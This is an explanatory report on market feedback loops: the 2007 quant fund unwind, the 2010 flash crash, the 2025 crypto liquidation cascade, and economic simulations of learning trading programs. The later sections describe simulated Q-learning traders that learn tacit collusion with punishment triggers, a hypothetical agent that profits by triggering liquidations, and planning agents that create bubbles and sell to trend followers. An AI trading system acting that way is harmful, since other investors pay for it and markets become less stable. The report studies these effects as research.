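
Most of the hardest-hit funds were market-neutral. Such a fund buys some shares and sells an equal value of others short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. If the whole market falls 5%, a fund with $100 million on each side loses $5 million on the shares it owns and gains $5 million on those it has shorted. It makes money only when the shares it owns do better than those it has shorted.

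The funds keep their models secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy from the academic literature. Every day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts the ones that did better:

position in share i = −(1/N) × (share i's return yesterday − average return yesterday)

N is the number of shares. If the average share rose 1% yesterday, the strategy buys twice as much of a share that fell 1% as of one that stayed flat.

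The strategy profits when prices overshoot. If somebody sells a share in a hurry and pushes its price too low, the strategy buys it and waits for the recovery, much as a market maker does. It loses when prices keep moving in one direction, either because the sellers know something other traders don't or because somebody is selling a large holding. Its losses are therefore a good sign of large liquidations, even if no fund used exactly this rule.

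Leverage in this trade is the total of both sides divided by the fund's own capital. With $100 million on each side and $100 million of capital, it is 2:1, the most that ordinary US rules allowed. Broker-dealers could sometimes support the same positions with $25 million of capital, or 8:1. A $2 million profit or loss is then 8% of capital instead of 2%.

Khandani and Lo argue that leverage had risen because profits had shrunk. Before trading costs, their strategy made an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.57% in 1998 and 0.15% in 2006. A fund that wanted to earn as much in 2006 as in 1998 needed leverage of nearly 8:1. Khandani and Lo therefore used that ratio for August 2007, though they had no data on what the funds had actually borrowed.

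| August 2007 | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 | What $100 of capital becomes at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | $95 |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | $85 |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | $75 |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | $93 |

A fund that held its positions until Friday evening lost about 7% over the four days, while one that closed them on Thursday evening lost 25% and missed Friday's recovery. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 2.95% on Thursday, but that can't explain the losses on Tuesday and Wednesday.

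### How one fund's sale becomes another's loss

Khandani and Lo call their explanation the "unwind hypothesis". One or more large market-neutral funds closed their positions quickly, and this moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Those funds then cut their own positions to limit losses, which moved prices further.

Suppose funds A and B each have $25 million of capital, own $100 million of one group of shares, and have shorted $100 million of another group. Selling $100 million of either group lowers its price by 1%, buying $100 million raises it by 1%, and smaller trades move it proportionally less. Neither fund may let its leverage stay above 8:1.

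1. Fund A loses money on mortgages and closes its whole share portfolio to raise cash. The shares it sells fall by 1%, and the shorted shares it buys back rise by 1%. An index made up equally of the two groups doesn't move.
2. Fund B loses $1 million on each side. Its capital drops from $25 million to $23 million while its positions still total $200 million, so its leverage rises to 8.7:1.
3. To get back to 8:1, B has to reduce its positions to 8 × $23 million = $184 million. It sells $7 million of the shares it owns and buys back $9 million of those it has shorted. Both prices move further against it, which costs it roughly another $150,000.

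With only two funds, the loop soon dies out. B trades about $8 million on each side in its first round and $0.6 million in its next, so the gain of the loop is about 0.08. But the gain adds up across funds, as it did for the five share-buying agents. If 12 funds like B hold these shares, A's $100 million of sales leads to another $96 million of sales. With 13 funds, it leads to $104 million, and the selling can grow until the funds' positions have shrunk or other investors step in. At 2:1 leverage, it would take more than 50 funds for the selling to grow like this. A fund can't tell from its own accounts whether the total gain is above 1.

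Khandani and Lo suspect that the first seller was a firm that ran several strategies and had lost money on credit investments. Funds take several days after the end of a month to value their portfolios, so managers may have first faced their July losses around 7 August. Shares were the easiest thing to sell. By Wednesday evening, many other funds had lost enough that they would cut their positions, either by choice or because their lenders insisted, and their combined selling would explain Thursday's losses.

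Friday's rebound is good evidence for this account. If bad news about the companies had moved the prices, they probably wouldn't have returned so quickly. The losses by company size also fit. When Khandani and Lo divided the shares into ten groups by company size, the strategy lost more than 8% over the three days in four of the middle groups, compared with 6.85% overall. They would expect large funds to favour those groups, because the strategy earned little on the biggest companies and shares in the smallest were too hard to trade in bulk.

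### What the risk models left out

A risk model typically uses past price movements to estimate how much a fund could lose, but much of that data came from years when far less money followed these strategies. In August 1998, Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management suffered ruinous losses, but the simulated share strategy showed no sign of stress. Khandani and Lo suggest that there was too little money in such strategies at the time, or too little leverage, for a liquidation to matter. A manager who tested a portfolio against 1998 would have been falsely reassured.

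The strategy may also have made itself look safer. It buys shares that are falling and sells shares that are rising, so the more money follows it, the calmer prices become. Calmer prices lower the estimate of risk, and managers can use a low estimate to justify more leverage. On this argument, the data looked safest when the trade was most crowded. (In Schmitt's theory, crowding can also make the model that did best on past data the worse one to use.)

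The simulated strategy's three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on its 2006 volatility. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Events that improbable should almost never happen, so the estimates were probably wrong. According to Khandani and Lo, Rothman, who analysed the losses for an investment bank that month, blamed risk models that did not allow for quantitative funds becoming "our own asset class, creating our own contagion".

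The funds could have lost money even if their strategy was sound. Khandani and Lo imagine a group of funds that buy every share with an odd identification number and short every share with an even one. If a large fund in the group closes its positions quickly, the others lose money regardless of the rule's merit.

Better risk models would have been of limited help. Even if all the funds had agreed to reduce leverage, each would have had a reason to break the agreement and earn more than its rivals. Cautious managers in 2006 would have reported lower returns than their competitors, possibly for long enough to lose their investors.

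### Copying and the decay of published strategies

Funds can end up with the same holdings without watching one another. Khandani and Lo point out that their researchers studied the same historical data and so found the same patterns, and that many used the same commercial risk software. The simulated strategy is a fixed rule, and nothing in the unwind hypothesis requires a program that learned during the week. The relevant learning had happened earlier, at many firms at once. (Traders built on the same language model raise a similar worry.)

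Academic journals are another common source. Researchers have published many predictors, which are features of a company or its share price that have correlated with later returns. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff tested 97 of them on data from after the original studies' samples. Compared with the original samples, returns from trading on the predictors were 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

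The period between the end of the original data and publication helps to separate overfitting from copying. Overfitting happens when researchers try many patterns and publish the ones that worked, some of which worked by luck. Those lucky patterns stop working as soon as the original data end, whether or not anybody has read the paper. Copying requires investors to know about the pattern, and most of them learn of it from the publication. A few may have traded on it earlier, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that overfitting could account for. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it.

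This subtraction works only if nothing else reduced returns after publication. Markets were also changing in other ways, and Khandani and Lo list better technology and smaller price increments among the reasons their own strategy declined. But McLean and Pontiff also found higher returns in shares that are hard to trade or unusually risky, which fits the copying explanation because exploiting a pattern costs the most in those shares.

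This decay may be good for everybody except the people trading on the pattern. McLean told Fortune (2012) that the trading brings prices closer to fundamental values. As the loop corrects the original error, it also removes the profit.

McLean and Pontiff also found that after a predictor was published, its returns became more correlated with those of other published predictors. A fund that spreads its money over ten published strategies may therefore be less diversified than the original studies suggest. If it also borrows more to make up for the lower returns, it becomes more exposed to a week like the one in August 2007.

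### What remains inference

Nobody has published the funds' holdings or borrowing from that week. The share prices are public, and newspapers reported some of the losses, but the forced sale and the overlap between portfolios are inferences. Khandani and Lo can't rule out that several managers decided to reduce risk in early August without realising how many others held the same shares. The hedge fund database they used to track the industry's growth relies on voluntary reports and omits many of the funds that made headlines.

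In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even the funds involved might not have known everything that had happened.

By then Khandani and Lo had examined records of individual trades and simulated five more portfolios based on well-known measures, such as a company's book value relative to its share price. They concluded that the unwinding had begun in July. They also found signs of two bursts, one between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and a longer one from the opening of trading until 1 p.m. on 6 August.

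A simulated market maker lost money during the week of 6 August but made money before and after. Khandani and Lo take this as a sign that real market makers began withdrawing some of their capital on 8 August. If so, liquidity fell while the funds were trying to sell, which would have raised the gain of the feedback loop.

### Crowded funds in 2026

Brokers now publish some information about crowding, though each sees only its own clients. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs's figures for human stock pickers, computer-driven "systematic" funds and multi-strategy funds. From the start of the Covid pandemic to the end of 2025, the three groups never each lost more than 0.8% on the same day. In 2026 they did so on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October.

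The October episode resembles 2007 in some ways. According to Xu Chao's Chinese-language article *Third Time This Year!* (2026), systematic funds were the only group in Goldman's figures to make money on 14 October, then had a 3.7-standard-deviation loss on 15 October. Early on the 15th, the shares hedge funds most commonly owned fell, while the ones they most commonly shorted rose. Prices move this way when funds sell the shares they own and buy back the ones they shorted at the same time. A Goldman employee noted that three supposedly once-in-five-years events had occurred within ten months, and concluded that the industry's risk models understate extreme losses.

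But the selling in 2026 also had a cause in the news. Investors doubted whether companies could keep financing AI spending, so some of the price falls may have been justified. The losses also weren't confined to quantitative funds. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026) reports October losses of 3.4% at Balyasny and 2.3% at Millennium, both multi-strategy firms, while D. E. Shaw's Composite fund gained 0.7%. The broader market didn't stay calm for long, either. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, rallied briefly and then fell 6.4% on 5 November. Funds had been reducing leverage at the fastest pace since March, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*.

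## May 2010 and October 2025: crashes fed by automatic selling

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. On 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency exchanges forcibly closed at least $19 billion of their customers' positions. In both crashes, automatic sales changed the market in ways that led to more automatic sales. But the programs followed fixed rules and didn't learn from the prices they moved, so the crashes are direct evidence about feedback loops and only indirect evidence about learning agents.

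### A sale that followed the volume

Investors were nervous on 6 May 2010 because of a debt crisis in Europe. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls in shares it owned. A joint report by the staffs of two US regulators, the CFTC (which oversees futures) and the SEC (which oversees shares), described what followed. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints the report's summary, quotes a New York Times article that names the seller as Waddell & Reed.

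The company used a common algorithm from Barclays Capital but chose the settings itself. The algorithm was set to target a selling rate of 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The rate followed volume on the theory that a busy market can absorb more selling. The company sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. The first 75,000 contracts of an earlier sale had taken it more than five hours, using a combination of manual trading and algorithms that also factored in price and time.

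The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very quickly and seldom hold much for long.

| New York time | What happened in the E-mini |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7% |
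| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| About 2:51 | The algorithm finishes selling |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to where it was before the drop |

The algorithm treated volume as a sign of liquidity. But a contract adds to volume every time it changes hands, so one that fast traders pass around adds far more than one that a pension fund buys and keeps. The algorithm's own sales set off some of this trading, which raised volume and made the algorithm sell faster.

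A simple model shows when such a loop runs away. Suppose other business accounts for B contracts of volume a minute, and each contract the algorithm sells changes hands m times within the minute. Total volume is then

Vₜ = B + m × 0.09 × Vₜ₋₁

The gain of the loop is 0.09m, so it exceeds 1 when m is above about 11. With B at 20,000, the algorithm settles at about 2,000 contracts a minute if m is 1 and about 6,400 if m is 8. If m is 12, it sells more every minute until the order is complete. These numbers are invented, but volume was a poor guide to demand that afternoon. In the 14-second burst, high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings.

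The price appears nowhere in the formula. However far it fell, the algorithm had no reason to slow down.

### Two kinds of pause

By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy the E-mini covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and the exchange used an auction to set the reopening price.

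The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in under six minutes afterwards, while the price was rising. It sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall, which suggests that the shortage of buyers mattered more than the speed of the selling. The pause probably helped buyers return, though we can't tell from one crash whether they would have come back anyway at such low prices.

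A different kind of pause made the crash worse in individual shares. Many market makers had set their systems to stop automatically after a sharp price move. Their staff then had to decide whether to resume trading, and some feared a disaster they hadn't heard about yet. Many firms reduced their offers or left the market, while customers' sell orders kept arriving. Some of these orders could be matched only with stub quotes, which are placeholder offers at absurd prices that let a market maker meet its duty to quote, so shares in some well-known companies sold for a cent.

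Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges and the brokers' regulator later cancelled them. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down 1,010 points, or about 9%, on the day, according to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010).

The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers at the same time, then let both resume at the same time. The market makers' own pauses protected each firm but removed buyers while sellers kept trading. After the crash, the SEC introduced circuit breakers for individual shares.

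### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every regular E-mini trade during market hours on 6 May and the three days before. They picked out accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings, and classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500, so the two groups were not going to absorb an order for 75,000.

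The high-frequency traders didn't significantly change how they traded as prices fell. On normal days, they tended to buy just before the price rose and sell just before it fell. They accounted for 34% of all purchases in which the buyer accepted a standing offer, but 58% of the last 100 contracts bought this way before a price rise. Market makers usually did the opposite and bought as the price fell. They did change how they traded during the crash, and some didn't trade at all that day.

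The high-frequency traders behaved as usual, but selling 2,000 contracts to get back to a normal inventory, which is routine on a calm day, can do real harm when there are hardly any buyers. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders hadn't caused the crash but had contributed to it, and recommended more use of short trading pauses. The published version only describes how the traders behaved and makes no claims about cause.

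### The argument over causes

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that not everyone in the industry accepted the regulators' account, in which the fund's sale triggered the crash. The sale was large enough to matter. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their positions sold over 80,000 contracts, while those adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The gap of 30,000 is slightly smaller than the 35,000 contracts the algorithm sold. But other investors sold more than the algorithm did, and the market had absorbed two sales at least as large in the previous 12 months, one of them by the same company.

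The market data company Nanex argued that the fund only posted offers to sell and waited for buyers to accept them. If so, it would be hard to blame the fund for pushing the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen, whose study Kirilenko and colleagues summarise, found instead that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. Menkveld and Yueshen also argued that the usual trade between E-minis and shares may have broken down, which would have cut the futures market off from buyers elsewhere.

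In 2015, US authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, a British trader, had contributed to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anybody accepts them. He pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, but his plea doesn't establish how much he affected the market on 6 May. Fake sell orders can scare buyers away, so his may have thinned the market further. They can't have sped up the fund's algorithm directly, however, because cancelled orders add nothing to volume.

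Thin liquidity is the strongest candidate for an underlying cause of the May 2010 crash, because it was visible before the sale began and makes every other explanation more plausible. Easley and colleagues found signs of severe adverse selection in the hours before the crash, which would have given market makers a reason to pull back. The fund's order explains why the price collapsed that afternoon, but a more liquid market would probably have absorbed it.

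### How a falling price forces sales

The sell algorithm of 2010 belonged to one company, whereas cryptocurrency exchanges sell automatically on behalf of thousands of customers. Most of this trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow a cryptocurrency's price and never expire. Some exchanges let customers hold positions worth up to 125 times their own money.

Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, explains the rules with the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 as collateral and bets $10,000 on a rising price. A 10% fall would wipe out the collateral, so the exchange closes the position, or liquidates it, after a 9% fall. If the exchange can sell at that price, $100 of the collateral is left. If the price is dropping so fast that the exchange gets only 88% of the original price, the loss is $1,200 and the trader's account is $200 short.

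Each liquidation is a sale, which lowers the price and can push the next trader over the limit. A chain of such sales is called a liquidation cascade. It can start without any trader panicking, because the exchange sells automatically according to a formula.

The exchange also has to find the missing $200, because someone who bet on a falling price has won that money. It first uses an insurance fund. If the fund runs out, most exchanges turn to auto-deleveraging: they forcibly close winners' positions and use some of the profits to cover the shortfall. *Auto-deleveraging*, from Hyperliquid, gives that exchange's formula for choosing whom to close first. The formula scores winners by profit and leverage, so if two traders have made the same percentage gain but one has five times the leverage, that trader's score is five times as high.

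Auto-deleveraging matches winners with losers directly, so it doesn't put another sell order on the market, but it can still cause one indirectly. For example, a market maker may own bitcoin and bet against it on an exchange, so that gains on one side offset losses on the other. If the exchange closes the winning bet, the market maker is left with only the falling bitcoin and may have to sell it. Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet* lists auto-deleveraging among the things that made the October crash worse, because so few buyers were left.

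### Friday 10 October

Markets were already uneasy because China had restricted exports of rare earth elements, according to Ved's *The Great De-Leveraging*. Then US President Donald Trump threatened to raise tariffs on China by 100%. Bitcoin lost more than $10,000 within minutes, according to the newsletter writer Molly White. *Inside the $19B Flash Crash*, by insights4vc, estimates that 87% of the liquidated positions were bets on rising prices.

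The best data come from Hyperliquid, which publishes every trade. Its forced selling peaked at 21:19 UTC, when it liquidated $641 million of positions in one minute. Chitra reports that the exchange also closed $2.1 billion of positions through auto-deleveraging within 12 minutes, and estimates that this took $45 million to $52 million more than necessary from traders with winning positions. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts the day's total at $2.05 billion.

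Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used these records to measure the gain of the loop. The calculation multiplies two numbers:

gain = fall in price per dollar of forced sales × dollars of forced sales triggered per unit of price fall

In the worst half-hour, $100 million of forced sales lowered the price by about 0.33%, and a fall of that size triggered about $20 million of further forced sales, so the gain was about 0.2. At that gain, the chain reaction adds only about a quarter to the initial selling.

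That is surprisingly low for the largest liquidation event on record. One reason is that a backstop fund at Hyperliquid took over 63% of the liquidated positions by value, so the exchange didn't have to sell them on the open market. If it had sold them and price impact had stayed the same, the gain would have been roughly 0.5. It could have been higher with fewer buyers per dollar of sales.

The measurement also covers only one exchange. Forced sales on Hyperliquid lower the price on Binance, the largest exchange. The lower price can trigger liquidations there, which lower the price on Hyperliquid again. Garcia Seuma didn't measure this wider loop but says it may have amplified the crash. Similarly, each fund in August 2007 contributed little to a loop that could grow out of control when all of them sold.

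A low gain would help explain why nobody has found a reliable warning sign. Garcia Seuma studied seven cascades between 2022 and 2025 and found that neither leverage beforehand nor market fragility predicted how severe a cascade would be. Traders' exact liquidation prices might predict severity better, but Garcia Seuma couldn't test that.

### Binance's part in it

Researchers know much less about Binance. It no longer publishes its detailed liquidation records, as *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes, and outsiders can't fully check its auto-deleveraging decisions. The $19 billion total is therefore a minimum.

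Critics blame Binance for some of the damage. Its customers could use USDe, a token meant to stay at $1, as collateral. According to CoinGecko, USDe fell to $0.65 on Binance during the crash, which made traders who relied on it look insolvent. The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* cites rough estimates that this caused $500 million to $1 billion of forced liquidations on Binance and may have spread panic elsewhere. The head of OKX, a rival exchange, argued that a Binance promotion had encouraged people to borrow against USDe to buy more of it.

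Binance replied that prices were lowest between 21:20 and 21:21 UTC, and that USDe and two similar tokens fell severely only after 21:36 (The Block, *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses*, 2025). In January it added that about 75% of the day's liquidations came before the problems with its price indices, according to Cryptonewz (2026).

Binance has an interest in this timeline, but Hyperliquid's public records support it. Nearly 90% of the forced selling on Hyperliquid's open market after the crash began had happened by 21:20. The fall in USDe therefore can't have caused the main crash, though it could have caused liquidations afterwards. AMBCrypto reports that Binance accepts its faulty index prices contributed to some liquidations, and Binance paid affected customers more than $328 million.

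The tariff threat, the heavy leverage and the shortage of buyers are well established. How much each exchange's rules added is still in dispute.

### What learning could change

The fund's algorithm would have sold in the same way under the same conditions the next day. A learning agent might have sold differently, which could help or harm. The studies of the two crashes don't test this, so the likely effects have to be inferred from how the crashes happened.

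A learning agent whose reward depended on the price it got could learn that selling quickly into a thin market is expensive, and stop selling for a while. But an agent rewarded for keeping its sales at 9% of volume would only get better at hitting that target. Even with a sensible reward, crashes are so rare that nearly all of the agent's experience would come from calm days, when selling quickly costs little. It could therefore learn to sell faster than is safe, and the mistake might not become apparent until the next crash.

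Market-making agents might learn that rising volume and falling prices predict losses, and start to withdraw earlier. This would make sense for each agent but could be disastrous for the market. If half of the buyers leave and price impact doubles as a result, a cascade with a gain of 0.6 would then have a gain of 1.2, and each round of selling would trigger a larger one.

An agent might also learn to profit from the fall. Suppose selling $100 million of a coin lowers its price by 1%, and buying it back raises the price by the same amount. The agent sells at an average price 0.5% below the starting price and buys back at the same average, so it gains nothing. Now suppose the 1% fall triggers liquidations that lower the price by another 0.5%. The agent still sells at an average of 0.5% below the starting price, but it buys back at an average of 1% below, and makes about $500,000 before fees.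 It could discover this trade by trial and error, without being programmed to trigger liquidations, much as some simulated traders have learned to cause price swings.

The same search for profit could steady prices. An agent that had seen several cascades might learn that forced sales push prices too low, and buy while the exchange is selling. The share-trading funds of 2007 did roughly this in normal times. The strategy works only if the agent still has money when the cascade comes and can tell a forced sale from a justified one.

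An exchange could also learn whose profits to take, and how much, which *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) treats as an online learning problem. Hyperliquid used auto-deleveraging more than 40 times in about ten minutes on 10 October, so a learning rule would have had many chances to correct itself during the crash. But traders would adapt too. If they learned that the exchange took less from accounts with low leverage, for example, some might split their bets across several accounts, and the rule would then learn from positions it had helped to shape.

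## Simulated traders that learn from prices they move

Some funds may already run programs that learn from prices those programs have moved, but researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, as Goldstein (2026) notes in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*. Economists have therefore studied such programs by letting them trade in artificial markets or by proving theorems about them. The results show what learning traders could do, but they are much weaker evidence of what such traders do in real markets.

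### How Q-learning works

Most of these programs use Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation. When the program takes action x in situation s and earns a profit π, it changes its estimate as follows:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × highest Q in the next situation]

Here α is the weight on the latest experience, so a program with a high α learns and forgets quickly. The discount factor ρ sets how much future profit counts. Suppose the estimate for an order is $100, α is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9. The order loses $30, and the best action in the next situation is estimated to be worth $90. The new estimate is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−30 + 0.9 × 90) = $95.10.

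The program updates only the estimate for the action it chose. To learn about the others, it has to try them, so it sometimes picks an action at random (exploration) and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimate (exploitation). It usually explores less over time.

The program doesn't need a theory of how prices form. If its own orders move the price, they affect both the profit and the next situation in the formula, so its estimates come to include its price impact.

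### A market with two informed traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put Q-learners into a market based on a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. In Kyle's model, an informed trader's orders reach the market mixed with those of people who know nothing, and the market maker sees only the total. Dou and colleagues repeat this for millions of rounds, each with a new asset of random value. Four kinds of trader take part:

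- Two speculators know what the asset is worth. Q-learning programs play this role.
- Noise traders buy and sell at random.
- A third group ignores news about the asset. These investors buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above.
- The market maker sets the price to keep both its inventory and its pricing errors small. It learns too, by fitting straight lines to the last 10,000 rounds.

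Before each order, a speculator's program observes the asset's value, the previous asset's value and the previous price, but never the other speculator's orders. It chooses among 15 order sizes. With 10 possible values for each asset and 31 possible prices, the program has to learn a table of 46,500 estimates.

An example shows what the two speculators could gain by trading less. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than average, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1.

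| Speculator A buys | Speculator B buys | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | $8.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | $6.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,500 | 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

The first row is the competitive outcome, since neither speculator can gain by changing only its own order. The second row is what a cartel would choose. But if B buys 3,000 shares, A does even better by buying 4,500.

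Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how far profits have moved from competition towards a cartel:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means competition and a Δ of 1 means a perfect cartel. In the example, a profit of $17,500 each gives a Δ of 0.75. Tacit collusion is when profits stay above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. It also makes the price less accurate. Competitive speculators push the price two-thirds of the way to the asset's true value, while the cartel pushes it only halfway.

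### Punishing large price moves

When there was very little noise trading, Δ averaged about 0.75 across 1,000 simulation runs, and the speculators earned about 10% more than they would have under competition.

The programs kept this up with a price-trigger strategy, which the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described in 1984 for firms run by people. Each speculator places small orders as long as the price stays near the level that small orders produce. If the price moves too far, both place large orders for a while, which reduces both their profits. In the example, A gains $2,250 once by cheating. If both speculators then buy 4,000 shares for two rounds, A loses $2,000 in each. Discounted with ρ at 0.95, as in the simulations, the two losses total $3,705, so cheating leaves A worse off.

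Dou and colleagues tested whether programs that had finished learning punish each other, since high profits alone wouldn't prove it. They first moved the price with an unexpected noise order. An order 0.25% of a speculator's usual size produced no reaction on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led both speculators to trade more aggressively in the next round. The reaction was similar for all three sizes, as expected if a trigger sets it off, and it was weaker in the round after that.

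In another test, Dou and colleagues forced one speculator to place a larger order than it had learned to. It made extra money in that round, and its rival lost. In the next round, both traded aggressively and did worse than usual. In the most convincing test, the researchers retrained the programs without letting them see the previous price. The programs did not learn to punish, and Δ fell to zero.

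Nobody programmed the trigger, and the programs don't reason about each other. Dou and colleagues explain how it can develop in three steps.

1. At first both programs order at random. Against a rival who buys 3,500 shares on average, the best order in the example is 4,250, so large orders come to look best in every situation.
2. As exploration fades, both programs place large orders all the time. The price moves far in every round, profits are low, and the programs give a low value to any situation in which the price has just moved far.
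3. Occasionally the price moves only a little. A large order then leads back to the low-value situation, so its estimate sinks until a small order looks better. Once both programs switch, small orders earn more and their estimates rise.

After a big price move, large orders still look best, and this leftover habit serves as the punishment.

The strategy works only if speculators can detect cheating from the price. In the example, a price rise of $7.50 could mean that A bought 1,500 extra shares or that noise traders did. Dou and colleagues found price triggers in most runs only when the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders was below about 3 units. The formulas in their paper give a typical speculator's order of about 120 to 160 units, so noise trading has to be tiny by comparison. The strategy also needs many investors who ignore news. Without them, the speculators have to trade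 cautiously to hide what they know, and the price then reflects mostly noise. The strategy also weakens with more rivals. In the low-noise market, Δ fell as the number of speculators rose from four to nine.

### Giving up after bad luck

With more noise, collusion first weakened and then grew again. At a standard deviation of 100 units, where noise orders are nearly as large as the speculators' own, Δ was back to about 0.7. (Goldstein's later summary describes no collusion at middling noise, whereas the paper reports some at every level.)

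This time the speculators did not punish each other, and they ignored an unexpected price move. When Dou and colleagues forced one of them to place a larger order, it earned more and its rival did nothing. In the next round the first speculator went back to its smaller order, giving up the extra profit.

The cause is a bias in how the program learns from its own experience. Suppose exploration has ended and a program chooses between two orders. The small one always earns $10. The large one earns $52 or loses $28 with equal probability, so it earns more on average, $12. The program starts with correct estimates of both averages, uses an α of 0.1 and ignores future earnings.

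| Large order | Result | New estimate for large orders |
|---|---|---|
| Before trading | – | $12.00 |
| 1st | +$52 | $16.00 |
| 2nd | −$28 | $11.60 |
| 3rd | −$28 | $7.64 |

The estimate is now below $10, so the program switches to small orders and never places a large one again. Q-learning updates only the estimates for actions the program takes, so the estimate for large orders stays at $7.64. If the program had been lucky instead, its estimate would have been too high, but it would have kept placing large orders, and the results would have corrected the estimate. Underestimates go uncorrected in the same way when a police force stops patrolling a district after a few quiet visits.

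This affects large orders most because their results vary most. Exploration could repair the estimates, and the simulated programs did explore a lot early on. But at the α of 0.01 that Dou and colleagues mostly used, the last 100 updates carry 63% of the weight in an estimate, so a short run of bad luck can outweigh everything before it. A smaller α helps. With an α of 0.001, it would take 52 losses in a row, or a longer and mostly unlucky stretch, to push the estimate in the example below $10.

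This bias would cost a program money if no other program shared it. When both speculators have it, each benefits from the other's caution. In the share example, buying 3,000 shares each was better for both than buying 4,000. Goldstein told Fortune (2025) that in both mechanisms the programs end up "not acting aggressively, and in the long run, it's good for them". Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

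A more careful learner can exploit a biased one. The table gives a speculator's Δ in the high-noise market for two values of α.

| | Rival's α is 0.001 | Rival's α is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Own α is 0.001 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Own α is 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A program earns more with the lower α whatever its rival does, but if both use it, they lose most of their extra profit. Dou and colleagues also let the programs learn which α to use, and found that both could settle on high values. The researchers suggest that traders may therefore stay with basic algorithms. In practice, though, each firm's engineers would choose α, and the profits in the table are a good reason to lower it.

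### Who pays

The speculators profit from different traders depending on the noise. Profits are averages per round, in the model's own units, and those of market makers are close to zero throughout.

| Standard deviation of noise orders | Each speculator | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |

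Two competing speculators would have earned about 49 each simply because they know what the asset is worth, so most of the 54 isn't due to collusion. The potential gain from collusion grows with the number of speculators. A perfect cartel of two earns only 12.5% more than competitors would, while a cartel of five would earn 80% more. But in the low-noise market, larger groups were worse at colluding.

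### Planning agents and bubbles

The programs described so far react to the latest price and value. A planning agent also models how its actions will change later situations, and takes this into account when it chooses. Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested such agents in a follow-up, which Dou (2026) summarises in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. Their market includes trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who bet against mispricing but have limited means.

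The planning agents learned to create bubbles. When good news raised the asset's value, they bought together and pushed the price above that value. Trend followers bought too, and the agents sold to them before the price came back down. The agents did the reverse after bad news. Goldstein reports that neither competing speculators nor the simpler Q-learners behaved like this.

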